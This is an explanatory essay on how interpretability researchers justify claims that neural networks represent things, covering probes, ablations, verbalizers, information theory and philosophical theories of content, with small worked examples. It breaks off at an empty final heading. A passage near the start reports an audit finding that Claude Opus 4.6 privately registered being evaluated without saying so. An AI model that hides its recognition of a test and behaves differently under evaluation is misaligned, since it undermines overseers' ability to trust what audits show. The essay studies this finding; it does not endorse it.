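# What it takes to show that a neural network represents something

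## What a representation claim says

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by what happens inside them. Researchers in the field measure the numbers a network computes between input and output, and they often sum up their findings by saying that the network *represents* something, such as a colour, a word's part of speech or the state of a game. Philosophers and neuroscientists have long argued about the same word, mostly with brains in mind. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, allows that there may be no single concept of representation that all its authors would accept.

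Three recent examples show the range of representation claims. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of a board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) credits Li and colleagues (2022) with showing that this model "internally represents the underlying board-state". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) start from the claim that large language models in general, the kind of system behind chatbots, encode the truth of statements along a "linear truth direction". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic report that an audit of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 found cases where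 the model "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated.

### Activations and layers

All three claims concern activations. A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes on a new list. An *activation* is the list at a given layer and position, and it changes with the input. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has one list at each layer for every token, which is a word or piece of a word (in OthelloGPT, a move). Each layer adds its output to a running total. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from other positions, and another part transforms the list at each position separately.

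*From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that OthelloGPT has eight layers and that its activations are lists of 512 numbers. After twenty moves of a game, for example, the activation after layer 5 at the latest move is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space, such as a "truth direction", is also a list of 512 numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number that measures how strongly the activation points along the direction.

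### Vehicle, content and relation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard philosophical distinction between vehicle and content to representation claims. The *vehicle* is the internal state that does the representing, for instance an activation or a direction. The *content* is what the state represents, which may be an object, a property or a whole proposition. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example that suits the Othello case, in which someone finds a grid of two kinds of seeds laid out exactly like the Othello game in progress. The seeds would be the vehicle, and the position on the real board would be the content. A representation claim also needs a relation between the two, since seeds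 can lie in a pattern without standing for anything.

| Subject of the claim | Vehicle | Content | Word for the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OthelloGPT | activations computed from the moves so far | for each of 64 squares, whether it is empty or whose disc it holds | "represents" |
| Language models in general | a direction in activation space | whether a statement is true | "encode" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | some unspecified part of its activations | that the model is undergoing an evaluation | "believed" |

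A researcher can correctly identify the vehicle, the network state that carries a representation, and still be wrong about what it stands for. For example, a direction might well separate the true statements in a dataset from the false ones but represent something else, such as how often people repeat a statement. Identifying the vehicle and identifying its content are separate questions that may need different methods.

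The last row also contains more than the other two, because it attributes a belief to the model. Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude, which is a stance that a system takes towards a proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the same proposition can be the object of a belief, a goal or a supposition, and that the difference greatly affects what the system will do. So even if some state in Claude Opus 4.6 has the content *this is a test*, it is a further claim that the model believed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues grant that they cannot check their measurements against the model's beliefs, because nobody can observe those.

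### Probes, interventions and verbalizers

Researchers support claims like these with three main kinds of tool. A *probe* is a separate small model that predicts a property of the input from an activation. The researcher collects many inputs, records an activation for each, and attaches the right answer as a label; for Othello, a short program can replay the moves and supply the true board. A *linear* probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For a yes-or-no property, the logistic function then turns the sum into a probability:

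$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant. For a toy activation of two numbers, $h = (2, -1)$, with $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -0.5$, the sum is $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$ and the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, without changing the network. If the property has more than two values, as the state of an Othello square does, the probe has one list of weights per value. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $g$ converts the sums into a prediction. The list $w$ is a direction in activation space, and training a probe is one way researchers find a truth direction.

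An *intervention* changes an activation while the network runs. The later layers then compute with the altered numbers, and the researcher compares the output with that of an ordinary run. Some interventions erase. Given a direction $w$, they subtract from the activation whatever lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the toy example this turns $(2, -1)$ into $(0.5, -1.5)$. The weighted sum $w \cdot \tilde{h}$ is now zero, so only the constant remains and the probe gives 0.38. It would give the same value for any other activation treated this way. The researcher can also save the part of the activation that lies along $w$ during a run on one input and swap it in for the corresponding part during a run on another. Or she can add a multiple of the direction to the activation, which is called steering. Each of these interventions gives her information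 about the later layers that she cannot get from a probe, because the probe is not part of the network.

A *verbalizer* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The one that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built has the same architecture as the model under study. The researchers insert an activation $h$ into its prompt, in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word, and the verbalizer writes a short text. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only this text and computes a list of numbers $\hat{h}$ from it. Both models first learn from activations paired with summaries of the text that led up to them. Further training then reduces $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The idea is that if an activation can be rebuilt from a text, the text must have captured much of what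 was in the activation. Other verbalizers learn from example answers instead. In LatentQA, which Barez and colleagues describe, researchers pair activations with questions about them and train the verbalizer to give the answers.

### The two uses of "feature"

Interpretability researchers often speak of "features" where a philosopher would speak of representations, and the word can refer either to something in the network that represents (the vehicle) or to what it represents (the content). *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on this distinction, collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "Features are connected by weights", which puts features inside the network, but they also described neurons "recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features are in the photograph. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used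 the word for what a neuron responds to, such as the colour red, but they also applied it to curve detectors, which are parts of a network.

Using "feature" for both something in the world and something in the network hides the relation between them, in which one represents the other. Suppose a researcher reports that she has found a truth feature at layer 12. If "feature" means something in the world, she has reported nothing new, since it was already known that some sentences are true. If it means something in the network, she has found a direction along which her true sentences differ from her false ones. That may be an important result, but it is not yet the claim that the direction represents truth. The name "truth feature" implies that claim without an argument, because it names the direction after its supposed content. If she had called it "direction 7", readers would ask what makes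 it a direction for truth rather than for something else her true sentences have in common.

Barez and colleagues avoid the confusion by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is both "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept's presence or expression. This definition is clear and places the feature inside the network, but it builds in the assumption that prediction and causal effect together suffice to tie a structure to a concept. A commenter on the essay found a different ambiguity harder to keep straight, between identifying features by their local statistics and identifying them by their effect on the whole computation, since researchers do both.

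"Representation" is similarly ambiguous. In machine learning it commonly means any internal encoding of data, without any claim about what the encoding stands for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, find nothing wrong with this engineering sense. They object to drawing stronger conclusions, which rely on the philosophical sense, without explaining what the relation consists in or what determines the content. Writers can easily move from one sense to the other in ordinary prose. For example, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for the general public, describes activations as the numbers in the middle of the computation and says in the same sentence that they "encode Claude's thoughts".

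### Reliable differential responsiveness

A thermostat is about the simplest device that raises the question of how a state must relate to what it represents. If the thermostat is set to 18 degrees, a metal strip bends and closes a switch when the room gets colder than that, then straightens and opens the switch when the room warms up. The thermostat has *reliable differential responsiveness* to the cold, a standing disposition to go into one state when something is true and into another when it isn't.

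A switch that has rusted shut does not qualify. It stays in the "cold" position all winter, so it matches the room on most days, but it would stay there in July too. A loose switch that happened to close just as the temperature fell does not qualify either, because a single coincidence is not a disposition to respond to temperature. Even a working switch is reliable only under some conditions, and one always has to ask which ones. For example, a lamp next to the thermostat will keep the switch open in a freezing room. The definition does not depend on the rest of the heating system, including whether the switch is wired to a boiler.

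Activations can have the same kind of disposition. If one direction in OthelloGPT gave a high value whenever the opponent had a disc on a certain square and a low value otherwise, even in games far from anything in the training data, the network would respond reliably and differentially to the disc. In the case of Claude, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats the checks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran as establishing that "some state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment", deployment being ordinary use by the public. This is weaker than the original claim, which was about a belief, since a thermostat also tracks a difference.

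If an internal state switches reliably with a fact, does it represent that fact? People who rely on a representation claim usually need it to hold in situations that nobody has tried. For example, an auditor might take the absence of a "this is a test" state as a sign that a model's good behaviour is genuine. A state that merely correlates with a fact may stop doing so in untried situations. In the research that *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds on, for instance, probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

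Chalmers thinks it plausible that even a thermostat represents the temperature, though it may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. The most permissive view that Baker and colleagues describe, which is common in machine learning, counts any state that carries information about something as a representation of it. On this view, a person's heart rate represents her excitement. A more demanding view requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, or to be in a format that later processing could easily use. Others hold that the system must actually use the information, and that it must be possible for the state to be wrong. In theories of function, which Landau and Keren trace to the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a state's content depends on the job that evolution or, in later versions, learning or design has given it. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that a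 state represents a thing only if that thing serves as a standard for whether the state is correct, and that this standard must be able to supply reasons.

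## The view that reliable responsiveness is enough

On the most permissive of these views, a state inside a network represents a fact if it changes dependably with that fact. The view is appealing partly because anyone who can read such a state can predict the fact. Baker and colleagues point out that neuroscientists work similarly when they show that a neuron's firing correlates with a property of a stimulus. They add that readers often take the word "representation" to imply that other brain regions use the information, which a correlation cannot show.

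A claim of this kind is easy to test. A researcher can record many pairs of facts and states and check whether one depends on the other, without first deciding what the system's goals are. The view also avoids a circularity that worries philosophers. A theory of representation should explain how a physical thing can be about something else, so it cannot start from a mind that already understands what its signals mean. For this reason, Fred Dretske started from information, which he wrote was "in this world before we got here" (*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, 1983).

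### Mutual information

The usual measure of dependence comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. It counts uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and a fair die has $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. The *mutual information* between a state $R$ and a fact $X$ is the average number of bits of uncertainty about $X$ that an observer loses by learning $R$:

$$I(R;X) = \sum_{r,x} p(r,x)\, \log_2 \frac{p(r,x)}{p(r)\,p(x)}$$

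Here $p(r,x)$ is the probability that the state has value $r$ while the fact has value $x$, and $p(r)\,p(x)$ is what that probability would be if the two were independent. If they are independent, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is zero.

Suppose a researcher has 100 statements, of which 50 are true. People commonly assert 50 of them, but not quite the same 50:

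| | People commonly assert it | People rarely assert it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 5 |
| False | 5 | 45 |

Now suppose one unit in a network, a single number in the activation, is high for every statement that people commonly assert and low for all the others. It carries 1 bit about common assertion, which is the maximum for a yes-or-no property that splits the statements evenly. For truth, two cells of the table have a probability of 0.45 and two have a probability of 0.05, whereas independence would give 0.25 in each. The sum is therefore

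$$0.9 \log_2 1.8 + 0.1 \log_2 0.2 \approx 0.76 - 0.23 = 0.53 \text{ bits.}$$

Someone who used this unit to guess whether each statement is true would be right about 90 of the 100 statements, but the unit carries only about half of the information needed to determine which ones are true. If any dependence is enough for representation, the unit represents both properties, though one less well than the other.

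### Dretske's lawful dependence

Mutual information is an average over many cases. Dretske pointed out that an average can tell us how much information a signal carries but not what the information is. There is no average of the news that one's grandmother has had a stroke and the news that one's daughter is getting married. He wanted a definition that gives a single signal a content, and in his 1981 book, which the *Précis* summarises, he proposed that a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

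$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some.

Dretske had several reasons for a requirement as strict as certainty. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could make $F$ and $G$ each 91 percent probable, and so carry both pieces of information, but fail to carry the information that $F$ and $G$ are both true. A chain of copies could also lose information even though no single copy did, because two links that are each 91 percent reliable can make a chain that is less than 90 percent reliable. And a person who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, so any lower threshold would weaken the connection between information and knowledge.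 Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, thought the requirement was a mistake, though not one that ruins the project. Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability of the fact. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that probes are good evidence that a network carries information in this general sense, and cite probes that read the board state from OthelloGPT with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

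Dretske's other requirement, which matters more for neural networks, is that the probabilities reflect a lawful dependence that would still hold in cases that never came up. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in but not about the room next door, even if both are at 22 degrees, because it would still read 22 if the room next door were colder.

If the researcher removes the ten statements on which truth and common assertion disagree, every true statement in the remaining 90 is one that people commonly assert, and every false one is not. On this test set, the unit carries 1 bit about truth and 1 bit about common assertion, and a probe that reads it will score 100 percent with either property as the label. She therefore cannot use accuracy on this test set to determine which property the unit represents. But the unit would still have been high for a false statement that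 people commonly assert, as the ten removed statements would have shown her. By Dretske's standard, it therefore carries no information about truth, even though the statistics on the test set are perfect.

Accidental correlations are a practical problem too. Landau and Keren discuss a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations between activations and target properties. Earlier work had reported that different models' activations grow more alike as the models improve, but much of that effect disappeared once Gröger and colleagues controlled for the size of the activation space.

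### Information, usable information and use

Baker and colleagues arrange the permissive view and stricter ones in three levels. Level 1 requires only information. Level 2 requires information that the system could use, because of its relevance or format, and Level 3 requires information that the system does use.

In one of their examples, a person watches a field of moving dots and has to judge which way the dots are drifting overall. Parts of her nervous system respond to the direction of single dots and others to the direction of clusters. Both kinds of direction are relevant to the task, so all these states may count as representations of direction at Level 2. But perhaps only some of them affect her judgement, in which case the others don't count at Level 3.

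Baker and colleagues hold that the later levels are "not necessarily more correct than the earlier levels". Different levels suit different questions. An engineer who wants to adapt a trained network to a new task needs to know what information she can easily extract from it, whether or not the network was already using that information. Level 3 would also exclude some states that matter for learning. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound alone cannot yet do anything with it, but the memory will become useful as she learns the language.

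This pluralism is a good reason not to argue about the word, but it does not make the three kinds of evidence interchangeable. An engineer who can predict truth from a state may call it a representation of truth, but she cannot conclude from this that the network relies on the state when it answers a question. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster about the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. Nobody said they published at a higher level than they thought, and some said they published at a lower one. Readers of those papers could easily mistake a finding at one level for a claim at the next.

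### Usable format

At Level 1, a later stage of processing can never represent more about the input than an earlier one. By a theorem of information theory, processing can preserve information about the input but cannot add to it. The retina would therefore represent at least as much about what a person is seeing as any later part of the visual system, and each layer of a neural network would represent no more about the input than the layer before it. This makes it hard to see what the later processing is for.

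Baker and colleagues answer that processing changes the format of the information. The signals that leave the retina already contain the information that there is a cup on the table. But the cup produces a very different pattern when it is nearer, turned around, or in shadow, and no simple rule picks out all the cup patterns and nothing else. In the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in primates, a linear decoder can read off some properties of objects because earlier stages have put the information into a usable form.

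An activation can fully determine a property but hold it in a format that is hard to use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the property is whether they match. A linear probe computes $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + b$ and classifies the numbers as matching if the result is positive. The results for the two matching activations, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, add up to $2b$, and so do the results for the two that do not match, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. To get all four cases right, the probe's result would have to be positive for both matching activations and for neither of the others, which is impossible when the totals are equal. If a later layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and a linear probe can read it.

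The decoder should be linear because a layer of a neural network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so the next layer could pick up in a single step any property that shows up in a weighted sum. A more powerful decoder might compute the property itself. For example, the rest of a person's visual system can recognise cups from the output of the retina. If a researcher attached a similarly elaborate decoder to the optic nerve and it recognised cups, she would learn little about the retina.

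Linearity is still only a rough test of usability. It may be too strict for brains, because single neurons can perform nonlinear operations. It may also be too lenient, because a neuron connects to only a few others and can't compute every possible weighted sum. Calling a format usable always assumes something about the user. Baker and colleagues compare the retina with an encrypted file, which one might describe as representing its original contents, but only for someone with the key.

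### Is the view too permissive?

Scrambling data reversibly preserves all the information in it. If carrying information is enough for representation, then a scrambled encyclopaedia represents everything the original does, even if no reader can use it.

Language models come close to this case. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, in standard transformers that generate text, two different prompts lead to different activations at the last token with probability one over the random choice of initial weights. They argue that the activation depends smoothly on the weights, in a strong mathematical sense, so the weights for which two given prompts produce the same activation form a set of zero volume, and ordinary training does not push a network into that set. They also searched for such collisions among 100,000 prompts,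 which make about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any of the models they tested.

The last activation identifies the entire prompt, and therefore anything that follows from the prompt, such as whether it contains an even number of vowels. This is true even before training, when the weights are random. If OthelloGPT meets the theorem's conditions, an untrained copy would also carry complete information about the board, because the moves determine the board. At Level 1, the untrained copy would then represent the board as fully as the trained one, despite having learned nothing about Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how this could mislead a researcher. A powerful enough probe might recover the moves from the activations and compute the board from them, using rules it learned during its own training.

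Defenders of the view can accept all this and still say that some information is much easier to extract than the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts exactly, but they needed the activations at every position, and their algorithm finds each token in turn by running candidates through the network until one produces matching activations. For 20-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, this took 28 seconds on average, and more than an hour when the candidates came in random order. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of the same problem, also attributes the difficulty to computing the answer efficiently, since the activations allow only one answer. No layer of a language model carries out this kind of trial-and-error search. If the view requires information to be in a usable format, the last activation no longer automatically represents the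 original text, but defenders must then concede that information alone is not enough.

Even if the information must be in a usable format, the view still counts too many things as representations. Baker and colleagues note that Level 1 makes every effect a representation of its causes, so that green leaves represent past sunlight, and every cause a representation of its effects. Mutual information is symmetric in $R$ and $X$, so a thermostat carries exactly as much information about the room as the room carries about the thermostat, and the information is easy to read in both directions.

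One could count only internal states, and only facts that help to cause them. This stops the room from representing the thermostat, but it would also stop a state in a language model from representing the word the model is about to produce, because that word lies in the future. The leaves would be excluded only because nobody regards them as the inside of a system. A defender might instead accept that the leaves represent something. There is nothing mysterious about tree rings indicating a tree's age or smoke indicating fire. Philosophers call this relation natural meaning, and smoke that naturally means fire cannot occur without a fire. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, most philosophers think that thoughts must have another kind of meaning, because a thought can be false.

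### The disjunction problem

Suppose some state in a person's brain occurs whenever she sees a horse. One dark night she sees a cow, and the same state occurs. We would naturally say that the state means *horse* and that she has made a mistake. But the state responds both to horses and to cows at night, so an account based only on what it responds to seems to give it the content *horse, or cow at night*. In that case she has made no mistake, because a cow at night fits that content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the *disjunction problem* in the 1980s, after the "or".

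*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue with comments, applies the problem to interpretability research. An activation direction in an image model might represent horses but sometimes respond to cows in the dark by mistake. A researcher who lists the inputs that activate it will find a mixture of animals, and may wrongly conclude that the direction has several unrelated meanings. The list can't rule this out, because it would be the same whether the direction had several meanings or had one meaning and the network was sometimes wrong.

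Some people accept that a network's states represent disjunctions. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes the temptation to think that AI systems represent "massively disjunctive properties" that humans could neither express nor understand. On this view, any input that triggers a state is part of what the state means, so the network almost never misrepresents anything. The view would also make representation claims useless to anyone who wants to know what a network represents as true.

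An early alternative was to count only what triggers the state under normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. This rules out the cow but not the image of a horse on the retina, which precedes the state under those conditions too. It also doesn't settle whether the state represents *horse* or *horse in good light*.

Fodor's own answer, published in 1987 and refined in 1990, is *asymmetric dependence*. Cows at night trigger the state only because they look like horses, and horses trigger it. If horses stopped triggering the state, cows would stop too. But if cows stopped triggering it, for example because the person learned to tell the two animals apart in the dark, horses would still trigger it. The error depends on the correct response but not vice versa, so the state means *horse*. The account needs only facts about what would happen if various connections were different,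 and in that respect it stays close to the responsiveness view.

This account gives the right answer for the 100 statements. The unit's activation tends to be high for true statements only because people tend to assert true statements. If the unit stopped responding to common assertion, it would stop tracking truth too. But it would still track what people assert if they began to assert falsehoods as often as truths. The unit therefore represents common assertion, and a researcher can gather evidence for this by testing it on statements that are commonly asserted but false, or true but rarely asserted.

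Retinal images remain a difficulty, and language models raise a similar one. A person's response to horses depends on the light that reaches her eyes, so a causal theory must explain why her state means horse rather than a pattern of light. OthelloGPT responds to the board only through the list of moves it receives. Its response to a disc on a certain square therefore depends on its response to certain sequences of moves, and on a strict reading of asymmetric dependence, it might represent those sequences rather than the board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no causal theory has won general agreement, and that attempts to pick out the right causes repeatedly risk assuming the meanings they should explain.

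### Can a state that only responds be wrong?

On Dretske's definition, information cannot be false. He compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. When a cow at night triggers the horse state, the state fails to carry the information that there is a horse. Dretske therefore did not treat belief as information alone, and he explained false beliefs by the information-carrying role that a state acquires during learning.

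Weaker definitions help only to a limited extent. If a state only has to make a fact probable, it can occur when the fact does not hold, which looks like error. But whether it is an error depends on what the state represents. In the example, the unit's activation is high for five false statements. These responses are errors if the unit represents truth, but correct if it represents common assertion. This objection therefore leads back to the disjunction problem.

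Measures of information also miss some obvious mistakes. Baker and colleagues consider a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, so she reaches to the left for an object on her right. Each position of the object still produces a distinct visual state, so her visual system carries as much information about position as it did without the glasses, and measuring that amount doesn't reveal her error.

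A commenter on the dialogue about horses proposes a test for error that needs no theory of function. A person is mistaken about the cow if the state leads her to predict wrongly, for instance that she will see a horse when she shines a torch on the animal. If she expects a horse and a cow with equal confidence, then *horse, or cow at night* may be a fair account of what the state means. The test is sensible and could be applied to a network, but it relies on what the state causes, which the responsiveness view was supposed to do without.

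At Level 2, a researcher can instead judge a response against a task. Suppose a brain area responds both to faces and to electric outlets, which people sometimes see as faces. At Level 1, it correctly represents the presence of a face or an outlet. At Level 2, if its task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. Baker and colleagues grant, however, that Level 2 offers no way to settle a disagreement about what the task is.

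### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan holds in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, that this disagreement does not need a final answer. She denies that a state has to stand in any special relation to the thing it is about. To explain how an animal sees, a scientist describes a causal process mathematically and adds facts about the animal's surroundings, for example that edges in the scene reliably cause a certain state. When the scientist then says that the state represents an edge, she is giving what Egan calls a gloss, an informal description that she chooses for some purpose. The same state could have had a different content or no content.

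Egan's example is a state in a frog's brain that correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. A biologist interested in the frog's place in its environment may interpret the state as meaning *fly*. *Food* is more helpful for explaining how the frog survives, and *small dark moving thing* is more helpful for studying how the prey-catching mechanism works. The state is right or wrong only relative to one of these descriptions. The disjunction problem is then less urgent, because there is no single correct content to find. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, an online discussion, she remarks that neither information-based nor function-based theories pick out contents as specific as those we assume mental representations have.

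Some disagree that content is so dispensable. A reader of Egan's summary objected that describing something as a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it. She replied that scientists do use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but that the explanation itself need not mention content. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) argues against her that content is a real part of the explanation in some areas of neuroscience. Egan is also a realist about vehicles, the internal states themselves, and Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call this realism and her view of content "uneasy bedfellows".

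Egan's account at least doesn't change the facts about responsiveness. A researcher may describe the unit in the example as a truth detector if that suits her purposes, but its activation will still be high for the five false statements that people commonly assert. However, Egan gives up the idea that the network could be wrong by its own standards. If an auditor asks whether a model has mistaken a test for ordinary use, Egan's answer will depend on how the auditor has chosen to describe the model's state, and why.

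## The view that the information must be used and can be wrong

On a stricter view than the last one, a state represents a fact only if the rest of the system uses the information the state carries, and only if the state can be wrong. Use by the rest of the system is the third of the levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish. A thermostat switch that isn't wired to a boiler still responds to the temperature, but on this view it represents nothing, because nothing in the house depends on it.

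The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this view into tests that researchers could run on a language model. In one of her examples, an early language model called BERT has learned to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation is true only if BERT has activations that carry information about parts of speech, its classifications depend on that information, and one of those activations wrongly indicated that "waltzes" was a verb.

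Harding's criteria generalise these requirements. Her *information* criterion requires the activations to carry information about a property $Z$, such as part of speech. The *use* criterion requires the system to use this information to perform its task. The *misrepresentation* criterion requires that an activation could, in principle, misrepresent $Z$ for some input. She offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

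### Testing for information

Harding divides the network at some layer. The layers up to that point turn an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and the later layers turn $h(s)$ into an output. She also assumes a task, which is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe $g$ on some of the inputs and tests it on $n$ others. The probe succeeds if its average loss is below some threshold $\tau$:

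$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} -\log_2 g_{z(s)}(h(s)) < \tau$$

Here $g_{z(s)}(h(s))$ is the probability that the probe gives to the true label. The probe must usually give that label a high probability on inputs it was not trained on.

The probe's expected loss cannot be smaller than the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once the activations are known. So if $Z$ has 1 bit of uncertainty and the probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about $Z$. One successful probe is enough to show that the activations meet the criterion, but if a probe fails, a better one might still succeed.

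### Testing for use

To test for use, the researcher reduces the information about $Z$ in an activation, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse. This is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers read $Z$. An engineer can list every multiplication they perform without learning which ones deal with parts of speech. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for these layers, and considers the set $G$ of all successful probes that read $Z$ in a way the layers plausibly could. She provisionally suggests limiting $G$ to linear probes that are no larger than their accuracy requires.

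An intervention $f$ replaces the activation $h(s)$ with $f(h(s))$. It *ablates* $Z$, or removes information about it, if for every probe $g$ in $G$

$$H\big(g(f(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g(h(s))\big),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of the probabilities that the probe gives. In words, every stand-in must become less sure of the label. For example, a probe that gives "waltzes" a 90 percent chance of being a verb and a 10 percent chance of being a noun has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. If the intervention moves both figures to 50 percent, the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. It makes no difference here that the probe favoured the wrong label to begin with.

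The intervention must also leave other properties alone. For every other property $Y$ and every plausible, successful probe $g_Y$ for it, Harding requires

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(f(h(s)))\big) \approx 0.$$

The quantity on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Probes for other properties must therefore give almost the same answers as before, a requirement Harding calls the control condition. Without it, a researcher might damage information about sentence structure and wrongly conclude that the model needed information about parts of speech.

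The activation passes the test for use on a given input if an intervention that meets both conditions makes the output worse "in an expected way". In an example Harding credits to an anonymous referee, a model continues the words "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular, erasing that information should move both probabilities towards 50 percent. A change to 99 percent "was" and 1 percent "were" might also make the output worse, but it would not count as evidence for use because the verb would still be singular. If the output gets worse on inputs where grammatical number is irrelevant, Harding takes this as a sign that the intervention has disturbed some other property.

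### Testing for misrepresentation

An ablation makes an activation less definite about $Z$. To test for misrepresentation, Harding instead changes which label the activation indicates. A *modify* intervention moves every stand-in probe closer to some chosen distribution of labels $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, g(f(h(s)))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, g(h(s))\big)$$

It must also meet the control condition. She calls an intervention *correct* if $q$ is the truth about the input. An activation misrepresents $Z$ if and only if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way.

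In the BERT example, the researcher would push the activation from "verb" towards "noun". If a probe's probability for "noun" rises from 10 to 80 percent, the probe's divergence from the truth drops from 3.3 bits to 0.3. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the activation misrepresented "waltzes". If that probability does not rise, the explanation fails for this activation, though the mistake could still lie in another layer. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, they would not misrepresent the word's part of speech, because they would not represent it at all.

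No experiment can fully meet these conditions, because nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding treats her definitions as an ideal. An experiment comes closer to it by using several probes, controlling for many other properties, and making the smallest change to the activation that has the intended effect.

### A network with two units

A very small network shows how these tests can disagree with a probe. Let $Z$ be whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The activation consists of two units, $a$ and $b$, and both are 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The network has to choose between "is" and "are", and the output depends only on $a$:

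$$P(\text{are}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4a}}$$

A probe that reads $a$ and a probe that reads $b$ each predict whether the subject is singular or plural with 100 percent accuracy. The researcher then gives the network a sentence with a singular subject and intervenes on each unit.

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −1 | 2% |
| erase $b$ | −1 | 0 | 2% |
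| set $b$ to the wrong value | −1 | 1 | 2% |
| erase $a$ | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| set $a$ to the wrong value | 1 | −1 | 98% |

Unit $a$ passes the test for use, and unit $b$ fails it. When the researcher sets $a$ to the wrong value, the network answers just as it would for a plural subject.

The researcher has to be more careful if she treats the two units as a single activation. A probe trained on both might put all its weight on $b$, because $b$ is enough for a perfect score. If she erases that probe's direction, the output stays the same, and she may wrongly conclude that the network does not use information about number. This is why Harding's definition covers every plausible probe. A probe that reads $a$ still predicts number with the same confidence, so she has not ablated number. If she erases both units, the probability of "are" goes to 50 percent.

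So far neither unit has been wrong, so a correct intervention has had no error to fix. But suppose the network receives "the man with the children", and $a$ takes the value 1 because "children" is the nearest noun. The network then gives "are" a higher probability than "is". If the researcher changes $a$ to −1, "is" becomes more probable. By Harding's test, $a$ misrepresented the number of the subject.

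### Other lists of criteria

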